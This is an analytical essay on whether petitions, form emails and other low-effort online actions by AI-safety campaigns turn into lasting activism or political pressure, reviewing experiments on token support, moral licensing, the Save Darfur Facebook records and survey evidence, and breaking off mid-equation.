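# Does low-cost digital engagement build lasting political pressure on AI safety?

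## What low-cost digital engagement is, and what would count as lasting pressure

Low-cost digital actions are political actions that a person can take online in minutes and at little risk, such as signing a petition or sending a lawmaker a campaign's pre-written email. Groups that campaign on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) ask the public to take many such actions. Several of these groups want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks, because they think it could lead to human extinction.

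The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has a web form called *Contact your Legislators*. A US voter enters her details, and the software finds her representative and two senators and drafts a message that she can edit before sending. If she leaves the draft unchanged, she could finish in under a minute. The institute forwards any reply to her. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* allows one to three minutes for a similar tool, which also covers letters and phone calls. It directs people who can spare five minutes a week to MicroCommit, a service that gives them small tasks. A form email is a campaign-written message that many people send with few or no changes.

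### What the campaigns ask for

The groups behind these tools make very different demands. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* helps people write in favour of "responsible AI development and regulation", which a government could satisfy with measures as modest as rules on testing. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Its *Email Builder* supplies a template and urges senders to add their own reasons and recent local news. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies in several countries, seeks a worldwide ban on superintelligence and declines to support measures that it thinks do not address the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres. Irreplaceable, a newer American group, demands a freeze on AI. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* put a petition beside the sign-up for a walkout on 20 October 2026, so visitors could choose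 between an act that takes seconds and one that takes part of a working day.

Organisations that mainly work on other issues have joined in. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, is a form email supporting a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and model reviews in place, and set up a cabinet-level agency to monitor AI systems. Unions and religious bodies signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI.

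How much pressure a campaign needs depends on how much it asks for. A few hundred emails might get a lawmaker to ask a question about testing, but they seem very unlikely to secure a global ban.

### From a click to a decision

Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, reported that large American advocacy groups tend to assume that small shows of support lead to deeper involvement, and that attention to a cause leads officials to act on it. Both are empirical claims, and either can be false while the other is true. It helps to ask separately whether emailing a lawmaker changes what the sender does next, whether it changes what the lawmaker does, and whether either change lasts. A campaign could turn thousands of clickers into local volunteers without ever shifting a vote, or it could stop a bill within a week through the volume of mail from people who take no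 further action.

Escalation means that the small act makes the sender more likely to take a more demanding one later, such as attending a rally, and substitution means that it makes her less likely to. If the act has no effect, her later behaviour is the same as it would have been anyway. All three definitions compare her behaviour with what she would have done if nobody had offered her the small act. No one can observe that directly, which causes most of the difficulty in studying this subject.

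### The slacktivism charge and the ladder

Critics of online campaigning have mostly feared that it replaces other forms of activism, and they call the kind they dislike "slacktivism". One of the term's claimed inventors says it was originally a compliment. The Living Library's *Slacktivism* quotes the political scientist Henrik Serup Christensen, who traced the term to a 1995 seminar series where Fred Clark and Dwight Ozard used it, as a contraction of "slacker activism", for young people's small bottom-up efforts to change society.

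The hostile sense of "slacktivism" owes much to Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics. In an essay carried by NPR (2009), he called it "feel-good online activism that has zero political or social impact". That is a claim about officials and institutions, but he thought the real issue was whether the availability of an online option draws people away from demonstrations, leafleting and labour organising. He had in mind people who might otherwise have confronted a regime in person, at the risk of arrest or torture. He conceded that he had no good answer, and that only very large-scale research could supply one.

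Open Society Foundations' *Five Reasons Not to Use the Word "Slacktivism"* disputes the idea that activists sign e-petitions instead of going to rallies. It argues that politically active people are active both online and offline, and that inactive people would never have gone to the rally anyway. The argument has some merit, because substitution requires people who would otherwise have done something more demanding, and there may be very few of them among those who only recently heard of superintelligence. There are more among long-standing supporters, so substitution remains a concern. The article also cites a 2011 review in which Christensen found no evidence for substitution, and it describes the click as a new bottom rung on a "ladder of engagement".

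Organisers used the idea of a ladder of engagement before online campaigning existed. *Ladder of engagement*, part of Beautiful Trouble's collection of activist methods, defines it as a planned pathway from low-effort support to higher levels of commitment. It traces the image to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" and credits Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign with making it popular. Arnstein's ladder measured how much power officials share with citizens, and organisers adapted it to measure how much citizens do. *Increase Your Volunteers’ Involvement*, a training guide from the climate group 350.org, gives a sample ladder that starts with signing a petition, moves through writing a letter, attending a rally and facilitating a meeting, and ends with personal sacrifice. The guide adds that people differ, and that some who dread phone calls would happily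 risk civil disobedience.

Few organisers think low-cost actions are enough on their own. Beautiful Trouble complains of petitions that bring a short surge, after which the same small group is back to running everything. Its advice is that "activities attract, relationships retain." David Karpf, who studies advocacy groups, argued in *Online Political Mobilization from the Advocacy Group's Perspective* (2010) that mass emails are a cheaper version of the photocopied postcards of earlier campaigns, and that groups use them as one tactic among several. Of the 836 requests for action he collected from 70 progressive organisations over six months, only 202 were email petitions, according to the Journalist's Resource's *Online political mobilization and advocacy groups*. The organisations asked members to attend a local rally or host a house party twice as often as they asked them to contact a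 federal agency. These figures count requests and don't show how many members turned up.

So the two camps are partly arguing about different things. Morozov pictured a click by itself, while the organisers picture a click followed by a phone call, an invitation and a meeting. A petition that is useless by itself could still be useful when organisers follow up with the people who signed it.

### Why "people who sign also march" proves nothing about cause

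A survey of 2,000 American adults by Georgetown University and the public relations firm Ogilvy found that those who took part in slacktivism were twice as likely to volunteer as those who did not. Lee and Hsieh (2013) cite the survey in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* and explain that it cannot show whether clicking leads to volunteering, because people who are already engaged may simply do both.

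This problem is called selection bias. J-PAL's *Rural Sanitation in Indonesia*, a teaching case from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, illustrates it with an optional after-school tutoring programme. Pupils who sign up may be keener than the rest or have lower grades. Either way, comparing them with pupils who don't sign up gives a wrong estimate of tutoring's effect.

The ladder has the same problem. Beautiful Trouble describes a Ugandan anti-corruption campaign in which 70 people took part in an online training and 45 of them went on to a conference. About 64 per cent therefore moved from one stage to the next, a figure known as the conversion rate. The training may have made them willing to go, or they may have been willing already and the training was just the first thing on offer. Delany, who writes on digital campaigning, takes the second view of ladders in general.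 In *The Ladder of Engagement is All About Self-Selection*, he argues that supporters move themselves up and the organiser's job is to give them appealing opportunities to do so. He calls the distinction semantic, which may be true for someone running a mailing list, but it is central to whether petitions produce marchers.

The remedy is to let chance decide who gets the offer. Take some invented numbers. A campaign has 20,000 people on its list and splits them at random into two halves. One half gets an invitation to sign a petition, and 2,000 of those 10,000 people sign. The other half gets nothing. A month later the campaign invites all 20,000 to a march, and 280 people come from the half that never saw the petition. The half that did see it might then behave in any of these ways:

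| Effect of the petition | Marchers among 2,000 signers | Marchers among 8,000 non-signers | All marchers, petition offered | All marchers, no petition offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (10%) | 80 (1%) | 280 | 280 |
| Escalation | 260 (13%) | 80 (1%) | 340 | 280 |
| Substitution | 140 (7%) | 80 (1%) | 220 | 280 |

In every row, signers march at a far higher rate than non-signers. Even in the bottom row, where the petition reduced turnout by 60 people, signers are seven times as likely to march. A campaign that looked only at its signers would therefore think the petition had worked in all three cases. Comparing the last two columns distinguishes the cases, because those columns cover everyone who got the offer, whether or not they signed, and everyone who did not get it. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison.

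Comparing the two whole groups understates the effect on signers, because four-fifths of the people offered the petition never signed it. In the escalation row, the offer raised attendance from 2.8 to 3.4 per cent, or 0.6 percentage points. Dividing that by the 20 per cent who signed gives a gain of 3 points among signers, from 10 to 13 per cent. This calculation, unlike the whole-group comparison, assumes that the offer doesn't affect attendance among people who decline it. That may be wrong, since refusing a petition could make some people feel guilty.

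Lee and Hsieh used the basic design. They showed some participants a petition on gun policy with an invitation to sign, showed others the petition without the invitation, and then gave everyone a chance to donate to charity. They assigned the invitation at random, but participants who received it chose whether to sign. Some of the main comparisons are between signers and non-signers, who may have already differed before the experiment.

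Experiments of this kind have two further limits. First, they need large samples to detect small effects. With 10,000 people in each half, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 60 marchers between 1% and 2% of the time. With 1,000 in each half, the same effect would mean 34 marchers against 28, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 40% of the time. A small experiment that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that there is none. Second, Morozov's question was about a society in which online options exist at all. Withholding one petition doesn't recreate a society without those options, because people can still sign many others.

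### Outputs, officials' acts and law

Campaigns know precisely how many signatures, messages and calls they generate. An official's response is a separate outcome, which may be a public statement, a question in a debate, the co-sponsorship of a bill or a vote. Passing a law is a further step, because a bill can gather many supporters and still fail.

Outputs are also easy to multiply, since the voter in Ohio sent messages to three offices with one click. ControlAI (2026) reports more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people in the US and UK, alongside support from more than 110 UK lawmakers. The counts of messages and senders measure outputs, while the count of lawmakers measures acts by officials. But ControlAI's staff had also been briefing lawmakers in person, so we cannot use these totals to separate the effect of the messages from that of the meetings.

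Selection bias is a problem here too. Legislators who receive the most mail about AI probably represent places where people already care about it, and might have taken up the issue anyway. As with petitions, researchers can address this by choosing at random which legislators receive messages, then comparing what those legislators do with what the others do.

### What lasting would mean

Pressure on an official lasts if the official still has reason to heed it months later, after the news that prompted it has faded. A running total of signatures cannot show this because it never falls, so the weekly rate is more informative. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition that people sign by text message, had 1,893 signers in late September 2026, of whom 881 had signed in the previous seven days. Checking whether people were still signing in December would be a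 better test of lasting pressure than the total.

Favourable opinion is not enough either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported 2025 polling in which about two in three American adults thought that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. A lawmaker can ignore such a majority if the issue has little salience, meaning that it has little effect on whom voters support.

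Better evidence of lasting pressure would be a person who takes an easy online action and agrees to a harder request months later, or a lawmaker who keeps backing a bill after constituents stop writing. Some campaigns try to encourage this kind of lasting involvement. ControlAI, for example, invites users of its UK contact tool to join local Citizens Chapters, where they meet others who share their concern. Such groups can continue after the news that prompted people to join has faded.

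How long the pressure must last depends on the demand. A campaign to block one vote may need only a week of intense pressure. Passing the Sanders–Casar bill is harder, because it lapses if Congress has not passed it by the end of the two-year term in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would need laws in several countries, a treaty between them, and inspections for as long as anyone could build it.

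## Experiments on whether a token act leads to more help or to less

Psychologists have tested whether signing a petition or wearing a badge changes how people respond to a later request for help. They call such acts token support, which means showing support in a way that takes almost no money or effort, online or offline. In some experiments people went on to help more, in others they helped less, and in others the act had no effect. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared different groups.

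### Why a small act might change the next one

The prediction that a token act leads to more help comes from the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a request small enough that most people agree to it is followed by a larger one. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual explanation, that people infer their own character from their past actions. On this theory, someone who signs a petition about superintelligence comes to see herself as someone who acts on the issue, and then finds it harder to refuse a request to phone her senator. Psychologists call this effect consistency. It should be stronger when the first act took some effort and when the second request serves the same cause.

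Moral licensing works in the opposite direction. After a good deed, people feel free to do less good, or even some harm. In one version of the theory, good deeds are like credits in a bank account, which people can later spend. In another, the good deed changes how a later act looks. For example, a manager who has just objected to a sexist remark can pick a man for a job without feeling like a sexist. An organiser would worry about the first version, because a supporter who has emailed her representative may feel that she has done her share.

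A related idea is impression management, the wish to look good to other people. Wearing a badge satisfies that wish with little effort, so the wearer then has less reason to volunteer. This applies only when other people see the act. A person who signs a petition alone has impressed nobody, so her wish to look good is as strong as before.

All of these could be true at once. Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues point out in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022) that opposing effects could cancel out, and an experimenter would then see no change.

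### Poppies in public and in private

In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested how being seen doing a token act affects later help. Their first experiment, with 92 people, used poppies, which Canadians wear in November to honour war veterans. They asked one group to pin on a poppy where others would see it, gave a second group a poppy in an envelope, and gave a third group nothing. Then they asked everyone for a donation.

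People who had received a poppy privately gave $0.86 on average, those who wore one publicly gave $0.34, and those with no poppy gave $0.15. The group with no poppy is the right comparison for judging whether a token act replaces giving, and it gave the least. On these figures, wearing a poppy publicly did not reduce donations, and receiving one privately may have increased them. Moussaoui and colleagues also object to reading the drop from $0.86 to $0.34 as substitution, noting that in two of the experiments in the series, including this one, token support made no significant difference compared with no support.

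The amounts of money are also tiny. At that average, the private group's 22 members gave about $19 in total, so one more $5 note would have raised the group's mean by roughly a quarter. The printed percentages are misleading too. Kristofferson and his colleagues report that 45, 30 and 25 per cent donated in the private, public and no-poppy groups, but their counts of 9 out of 22, 6 out of 35 and 5 out of 33 work out at 41, 17 and 15 per cent. (The group sizes add up to 90, two short of the full sample.) The printed percentages seem to be each group's share of the 20 donors. Going by the counts, wearing a poppy in public made almost no difference to whether people gave, compared with having no poppy.

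In later experiments in the series, people who signed a petition in private again offered more help afterwards than people who signed in public. But this difference disappeared when the experimenters had people think about the values they shared with the charity. Among people who already felt strongly attached to the cause, public support led to more help than private support.

That reversal is somewhat reassuring for campaigners, because substitution is mainly a concern with long-standing supporters. Much of what AI-safety campaigns ask of newcomers is also fairly private. An email to a representative, for example, goes to one office, and the sender's friends won't know about it unless she tells them.

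### What a random invitation to sign did

Lee and Hsieh ran their gun-policy experiment soon after the July 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, when petitions for and against a ban on assault rifles were open on the White House website. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 759 after discarding careless responses. Everyone read the petition that matched their view, and a randomly chosen majority were also invited to sign it. Participants then learned that they had a one-in-ten chance of a $5 bonus and could pledge part of it to charity. The charity was an organisation on their side of the gun debate for half of them and a children's reading charity for the other half.

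The result depends on which columns of this table one compares. The gifts are averages over everybody, including people who gave nothing.

| | Invited and signed | Invited, did not sign | All invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the related charity | 63% | 42% | 55% | 46% |
| Gave to the unrelated charity | 64% | 55% | 60% | 59% |
| Average gift, related charity | $1.20 | $0.84 | $1.07 | $0.78 |
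| Average gift, unrelated charity | $1.43 | $1.41 | $1.42 | $1.17 |

Lee and Hsieh do not report the column for everyone invited or these averages, but both can be calculated from the group figures in their paper. Their own analysis focuses on the people who signed and those who declined. Signers gave to the related charity more often than uninvited people did (63 against 46 per cent), which Lee and Hsieh interpret as consistency. Non-signers who gave to the reading charity gave $2.58 on average, compared with $1.99 among uninvited donors. Lee and Hsieh suggest that non-signers felt guilty about refusing and gave more to make up for it.

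Participants chose whether to sign, so the signers may already have been more generous or cared more about guns. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, past giving and attitudes, signers still had nearly double the odds of giving to the related charity. However, the researchers could only adjust for differences they had measured.

Comparing everyone invited with everyone uninvited avoids the problem. The share who gave to the related charity was about nine percentage points higher among those invited, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large around 12 per cent of the time. The evidence on amounts is stronger. The invitation raised the average gift across both charities from $0.98 to $1.25, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

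The increase was almost as big for the reading charity (about 26 cents) as for the gun organisations (about 29 cents). Consistency theory doesn't predict that, since signing a petition about rifles doesn't make someone a supporter of children's reading. Perhaps being asked to help in one way made people more willing to help in another. The experiment is fairly good evidence that an invitation to sign does not reduce small gifts, though it is poor evidence about the reason.

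The researchers also asked people how likely they were to take part in ten other civic activities in future. Signers were more willing than uninvited people to sign further petitions and to write to the government, but no more willing to protest, volunteer or attend a community meeting. A campaign with an email tool would hope for greater willingness to write to the government, but the effect was slight and signers had again selected themselves. With ten activities to compare, one weak positive result could also easily be due to chance.

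### Experiments that found substitution

Moussaoui and colleagues found few experiments in which people did less after a token act than people who never had the chance to perform one. One they name is *Substitute or stepping stone?* (Schumann and Klein, 2015), whose participants were students at a Belgian university.

The students filled in a questionnaire about the environment. Whatever they answered, the experimenters told them that their views matched those of a green group, which the experimenters had invented. All the students read the group's website, and a random half also had to write a supportive comment for it. The experimenters then described a panel discussion about a highway that would cut through a planned nature reserve, and asked the students how willing they were to represent the group there. Students who had written a comment averaged 4.08 on a seven-point scale, and those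 who had not averaged 4.78. In a second experiment, with 59 students, the averages were 3.56 and 4.28.

Everyone in the chosen half had to write the comment, so self-selection cannot explain the gap, which is an advantage over the gun petitions. But requiring the comment may also have removed the conditions for escalation while leaving those for substitution in place. Theorists of commitment hold that an act changes people's behaviour only if they feel free to refuse it, and someone following an experimenter's instruction has little reason to conclude that she is an activist. The samples were also small, both differences only just reached the conventional threshold for significance, and the students were stating their intentions about an event that would never take place.

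Schumann and Klein's explanation for the drop is that the students who commented seem to have believed that the comment had already helped. In the first experiment they felt less responsible for supporting the group offline, and in the second they thought it less important to contribute to its success. They did not report feeling more important or more confident, although critics of slacktivism usually say that clicking makes people feel good about themselves.

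A third experiment tested that idea on 48 students, all of whom wrote a comment. Half then read that the comment had secured the group's future and that the nature reserve could go ahead, and half read that a comment alone could not achieve this. Students told that the comment had succeeded were less willing to join a demonstration (3.66 against 4.86) and less likely to sign a paper petition. Because every student commented, the experiment cannot show whether commenting itself reduces later action. It does suggest that a campaign can make its supporters less willing to act by telling them that they have already won.

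Wilkins and colleagues (2019), in *All click, no action?*, also varied what people heard about their impact, and found nearly the opposite. They showed 143 students a campaign website about domestic violence against migrant women and let them choose whether to share an article on social media. Only 36 did. A randomly chosen message then said that social media support had either a large or a small effect on the campaign's goal.

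In the minutes that followed, students who had shared the article had less than half the odds of the others of signing a petition for the campaign, signing up for a demonstration or writing to a member of parliament. The students chose whether to share, but that usually makes a token act look better than it is, so a negative result deserves some attention. Sharing may still not have caused the difference, because some students may have been happy to help but unwilling to post about it in front of their friends, and so preferred a petition.

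A week later, the researchers asked which of 33 political actions each student had taken since, for any cause. Among students who were already active online and had read that sharing had a large effect, sharers reported about 17 per cent of the listed actions and non-sharers about 6 per cent. Sharers who had read that it had a small effect were no more active than non-sharers. Students counted as already active if they spent only around 13 minutes a week on campaign-related sites and posts. Only 17 people both shared the article and read that sharing had a large effect, so the estimate for the most active of them must be based on only a few students.

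These two sets of results can both be right. A supporter who hears that her email worked may reasonably conclude that this campaign needs her less and that political action in general is worth her time. A group that wants supporters to act again for the same cause would probably do better to tell them that their message helped but was not enough.

### Does the motive matter?

Moussaoui and colleagues tried to settle the dispute between consistency and substitution by changing people's reasons for helping. In three experiments on blood donation, they had participants imagine either helping an old person or trying to impress a job interviewer. A random half of each group then performed a token act. They expected the act to lead to more help from people thinking about helping and less from people thinking about their image.

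In the first experiment, with 184 people on a Swiss campus, the token act was accepting a badge, and the later request was to spend a few hours promoting blood donation to other students. Accepting the badge roughly quadrupled the odds of volunteering among people who had imagined helping, but made no clear difference among the others. In the second, with 145 people recruited online, writing a slogan had no effect on whether people intended to give blood. The third also tested slogans, with 154 people on campus two weeks before a real blood drive. Among those thinking about their image, people who had written a slogan were much less likely to report giving blood, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been anywhere from trivial to enormous. Among those thinking about helping, the slogan had no clear effect.

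So one of the three experiments supported one half of the theory, and a different one supported the other half. The researchers pooled the results using standardised effect sizes, where a value of 1 means that the averages of two groups differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The token act had an effect of 0.31 on later support among people prompted to think about helping (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.64) and −0.26 among people prompted to think about their image (−0.75 to 0.22). Both intervals include zero. The prompts may have been too weak. The researchers checked this in the second experiment and found that imagining a job interview had not made people noticeably more concerned with their image.

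Only one person in the first experiment refused the badge, but in the follow-up 68 per cent of those who accepted it admitted that they had never worn it. Counting outputs, such as badges accepted, can therefore overstate participation.

### Replications and pooled results

The evidence for moral licensing looks weaker than it once did. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken and colleagues, 2015) pooled the existing experiments and found an average effect of 0.31, but the effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. This suggests that experiments that found no effect were less likely to be published. When Kuper and Bott reanalysed the data in 2019 with corrections for this bias, one method gave 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is practically zero.

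Direct replications have also weakened the evidence for moral licensing. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken et al., 2014) repeated an experiment in which people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity. It did not find the effect in any of its three samples, of 105, 150 and 940 people. A large collaboration between laboratories did reproduce another result, in which people who had rejected sexist statements then made more discriminatory choices. But according to Ferguson and colleagues, the effect size fell from 0.87 in the original study to 0.15 in the replication.

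Ferguson and colleagues also found that the earlier reviews had included only studies whose authors expected licensing. This left out the foot-in-the-door experiments, which provide most of the evidence for consistency. Their own analysis covers both kinds, with 217 results from 31,242 people who had first done, recalled or imagined something good. They found reliable licensing only when the later behaviour was bad in itself, such as cheating (an effect of 0.25), and reliable consistency only in foot-in-the-door studies with requests for charity or help (0.44).

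This evidence supports organisers more than their critics. The pooled data show no reliable licensing for failures to do good, such as staying at home on the day of a rally. The studies that found consistency also closely resemble a ladder of engagement, since people actually do something small and then face a bigger request of a similar sort. But the foot-in-the-door effect is not dependable either. Moussaoui and colleagues quote a review that describes many failed replications and occasional reversals. Journals that favoured striking licensing results may well have favoured striking consistency results in earlier decades. Ferguson and colleagues concede that no current theory readily explains the pattern they found.

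Whether people are being watched may explain part of it. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) analysed 115 licensing experiments and found an average effect of 0.65 when someone was explicitly watching the participants and 0.13 when nobody was. Correcting for publication bias lowered these figures to 0.51 and roughly zero. Experiments run online showed no clear licensing effect. This fits the poppy result, where people with a private token gave the most, and it would explain why large online replications kept failing.

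The figure for people under observation is uncertain, however. It comes from 11 results and 546 people, and after the correction its plausible range runs from zero to 0.79. Experiments were not randomly assigned to have an audience, so those that had one may differ from the rest in other ways. Rotella and colleagues also left out conditions in which theory predicts no licensing, which probably raised their averages. If they are right, wearing a badge at work is more likely to reduce people's later help for a campaign than sending an email in private.

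Researchers have proposed several other conditions. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) lists studies suggesting that good deeds lead to licensing when they are recent or require no sacrifice, and to consistency when they are distant or require sacrifice. By both criteria, a one-click email would lead to licensing, at least if the next request appears on the confirmation page. But foot-in-the-door experiments also start with a recent act that requires little, and they find that people then help more. The study behind the claim about recent deeds has also failed to replicate. Donnelly says that the question is "not well-understood", which seems fair.

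A private token act seems slightly more likely to increase later help than to reduce it when the next request is also small. A token act may still replace further help, particularly when other people can see it or when supporters believe it was enough, but very few experiments have shown this in comparison with a group that did nothing.

### How far these results reach

All of these experiments measured something much smaller than what a political campaign needs.

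| Experiments | Token act | What people could do next | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kristofferson, White and Peloza, first experiment | Taking a poppy | Give small change | Minutes |
| Lee and Hsieh | Signing a petition | Pledge part of a possible $5 bonus | Minutes |
| Schumann and Klein | Writing a comment | Say they would attend an event, or sign on paper | Minutes |
| Wilkins and colleagues | Sharing an article | Report any political actions, mostly for other causes | One week |
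| Moussaoui and colleagues | Accepting a badge or writing a slogan | Agree to volunteer, say they would give blood, or give it | Minutes; about two weeks for the blood drive |

In the gun-petition experiment, only one participant in ten would get the $5, so the money at stake was worth 50 cents on average. Giving blood is the most demanding act in the table, and it takes one visit. A volunteer who meets her representative, joins a local group and keeps attending for months has to agree to help many times, often when the issue is out of the news. None of these experiments tested whether people would make that kind of repeated commitment.

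The effects may not last that long. Schumann and Klein expect substitution to wear off, because the wish to help a group returns after a while, and they call for studies that follow people over time. Consistency could fade too. If people learn who they are from acts that took effort, they should learn very little from sending an email that took less than a minute, and they may have forgotten it by the time a campaign asks for an evening of their time.

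Demanding requests also start from a much lower rate of agreement. Suppose the foot-in-the-door effect of 0.44 carried over in full. A standard conversion, which multiplies the effect size by π/√3 (about 1.81) and takes the exponential, gives an odds ratio of 2.2. That would raise agreement to an easy request from 46 per cent, the rate among uninvited people asked to support a gun organisation, to about 66 per cent. For a commitment that only 1 per cent would otherwise make, the share would rise to about 2.2 per cent. An email tool with 10,000 users would then produce roughly 120 extra volunteers, assuming that an effect measured mostly on small favours is just as strong for months of unpaid work.

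## Save Darfur on Facebook, and surveys that follow people over time

Records from the Save Darfur Cause on Facebook cover what people did after a first click for a much longer period than any of these experiments. The group campaigned about the war in western Sudan's Darfur region that many activists called a genocide. It used Causes, a free application that let Facebook users join a campaign, invite their friends and give money. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) compiles records of who joined, who recruited whom and who gave how much, from the group's first day in May 2007 to January 2010.

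### A million members and $90,776

By the end of that period the group had 1,174,612 members, who had given $90,776 in total, or about eight cents each. About 750,000 of these members had joined by the end of 2007, or roughly 100,000 a month. Over the next 25 months the pace fell to about 17,000 a month. Donations also slowed, with 59 per cent of the money arriving in 2007 and the rest in irregular bursts.

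Lewis and colleagues calculated rates only for the 1,085,463 people who joined in the first 689 days, so that everyone counted had at least 300 more days in which to act. Of these people, 72.19 per cent never recruited anyone and 99.76 per cent never gave money. That means 27.81 per cent (about 302,000 people) recruited someone and 0.24 per cent (about 2,600) gave money.

| What members did | Calculation | People | Share of members |
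|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in the first 689 days | | 1,085,463 | 100% |
| Recruited at least one person | 27.81% of members | about 301,900 | 27.8% |
| Recruited at least two people | 54.43% of recruiters | about 164,300 | 15.1% |
| Gave money | 0.24% of members | about 2,600 | 0.24% |
| Gave money more than once | 5.28% of donors | about 140 | 0.01% |

More than one in four members recruited someone else, which is a respectable share for a voluntary task. But only about one in 400 donated, and one in 8,000 donated twice.

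Lewis and colleagues compare the Facebook group's donation rate with that of fundraising by post, where 2 to 8 per cent of recipients typically give. Even 2 per cent is about eight times the Facebook rate. The Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million by post in the 2008 fiscal year, over ten times what the Facebook group raised in nearly three years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Facebook, since charities often write to people who have given before, and every letter asks for money. Still, the gap is large, and the group's members had all said they cared about Darfur.

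### How far a small core did the work

The most active recruiter brought in 1,196 people, and the most generous donor gave $2,500, nearly 3 per cent of the money raised. Lewis and colleagues also calculated the effect of removing the most influential 1 per cent of members, some 11,700 people, and everyone they had recruited directly or indirectly. This would have cut the membership by about 63 per cent and the money raised by 47 per cent.

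That calculation probably overstates how much the group depended on its core, because it assumes that nobody in those chains would have joined any other way. A student whose friends were all joining in 2007 could easily have received a second invitation.

The odds of donating were about 3.6 times as high for members who found the group themselves as for those invited by a friend. Among invited members, the odds were about seven times as high if the recruiter was a donor. Friends tend to resemble each other, so this doesn't prove that donors were persuasive, but organisers can use these findings as a rough guide to whom to approach first with a more demanding request.

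As the group grew, the average member did less. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people saw the membership figure on the page and assumed that others would contribute. A simpler explanation is that the keenest people may have joined first. Both explanations fit the records. If a visible crowd discourages effort, a campaign should be cautious about advertising its signature count, but if the keenest people simply join early, the count does no harm.

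In online political discussion, too, a small group of active users often dominates while most people stay silent. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans to discuss 20 political issues in private Reddit communities over four weeks. Participants who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were the most likely to post nothing. So inactive members may be interested in the subject but dislike how it is discussed. If so, more respectful and constructive discussions might bring some of them in.

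Other researchers think that members who seem inactive matter more than the Save Darfur figures imply. According to the World Economic Forum's *Does 'slacktivism' have any real impact?* (2015), Pablo Barberá, Sandra González-Bailón and their co-authors analysed Twitter activity around protests and concluded that online engagement helps a protest grow into a movement and last longer. *Is Slacktivism Underrated?* summarises their argument by saying that each slacktivist contributes little, but together they rival the committed core. This is plausible for spreading a message, because a million people who post once each can reach a very large audience. It doesn't help a campaign that needs donors or volunteers if those people give no money or time.

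### What the records leave out

Lewis and colleagues did not know members' ages, where they lived or what they did outside the application. A member who wrote to her senator every month, or who gave $500 by post, would appear in the records as someone who joined and did nothing more. The records also cover only people who were still members in January 2010. That may be why the recorded donations add up to less than the $100,000 or more that the researchers say members had given at the group's height.

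A harder problem is that nobody knows what the members would have done if the group had never existed. Lewis and colleagues conclude that Facebook "conjured an illusion of activism rather than facilitating the real thing". The low conversion rate supports the claim of an illusion, at least for anyone who took a million members to mean a million activists, but it is little evidence of whether the group increased or reduced activism. The records would be identical in either case. If 1,000 of the early joiners would have given to Save Darfur anyway, the group created about 1,600 donors. If 5,000 would have given anyway, the campaign lost about 2,400 donors because of the group.

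The study also covers only one cause on one platform. Lewis and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that earlier research had focused on successful online movements, which made social media look more powerful than it was. They thought Save Darfur should have done well because it had a huge membership and an urgent moral cause.

### People who act online are more active offline

Surveys seem at first to contradict this picture. *The psychology of online activism and social movements*, a research review by Greijdanus, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues (2020), found mixed evidence for slacktivism and concluded that online and offline activism mostly go together. One reason they give is that social media posts can mobilise other people to protest, which would be a benefit even if posting had no effect on the person who posts.

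The largest body of evidence is in Shelley Boulianne's *Twenty Years of Digital Media Effects on Civic and Political Participation* (2020). She searched for every survey that related people's use of digital media to offline activities such as voting, volunteering and marching, and found more than 300 studies. Her main analysis covers 251 datasets from 1995 to 2016. Several of the laboratory experiments asked only what people intended to do, and she left out studies with that weakness.

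The average standardised coefficient was 0.137, meaning that a person whose digital media use is one standard deviation above average scores 0.137 standard deviations higher on offline participation, usually after adjustment for characteristics such as age and education. This difference is small. If it were a simple correlation between two normally distributed traits, about 54 per cent of people with above-average digital media use would be above average in offline participation, compared with 46 per cent of those with below-average use.

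The link grew from about 0.03 in the earliest surveys to about 0.3 in 2016, although the 2016 figure comes from only three datasets. Boulianne attributes the growth to social networks, more interactive websites and tools such as the petition site Change.org. Her data can't confirm that, because she averaged together very different kinds of digital media use, such as reading the news online and signing a petition.

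*Young People, Digital Media, and Engagement* pools 106 surveys of young people and covers acts closer to those that AI-safety campaigns request. It reports a very strong relationship between joining political groups or signing petitions online and taking part in politics offline, though selection bias could explain this. *It's more than just a click* (projects21, 2015) describes a 2015 survey of Greenpeace supporters. Highly committed supporters took more low-cost digital actions, and people who took more of those actions also had stronger intentions to act offline.

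### What a panel adds

A panel survey interviews the same people two or more times, which helps researchers work out what came first. Suppose that they interview people in March and again in October. They can then estimate two equations:

offline activity in October = *a* × offline activity in March + *b* × online activity in March + other factors

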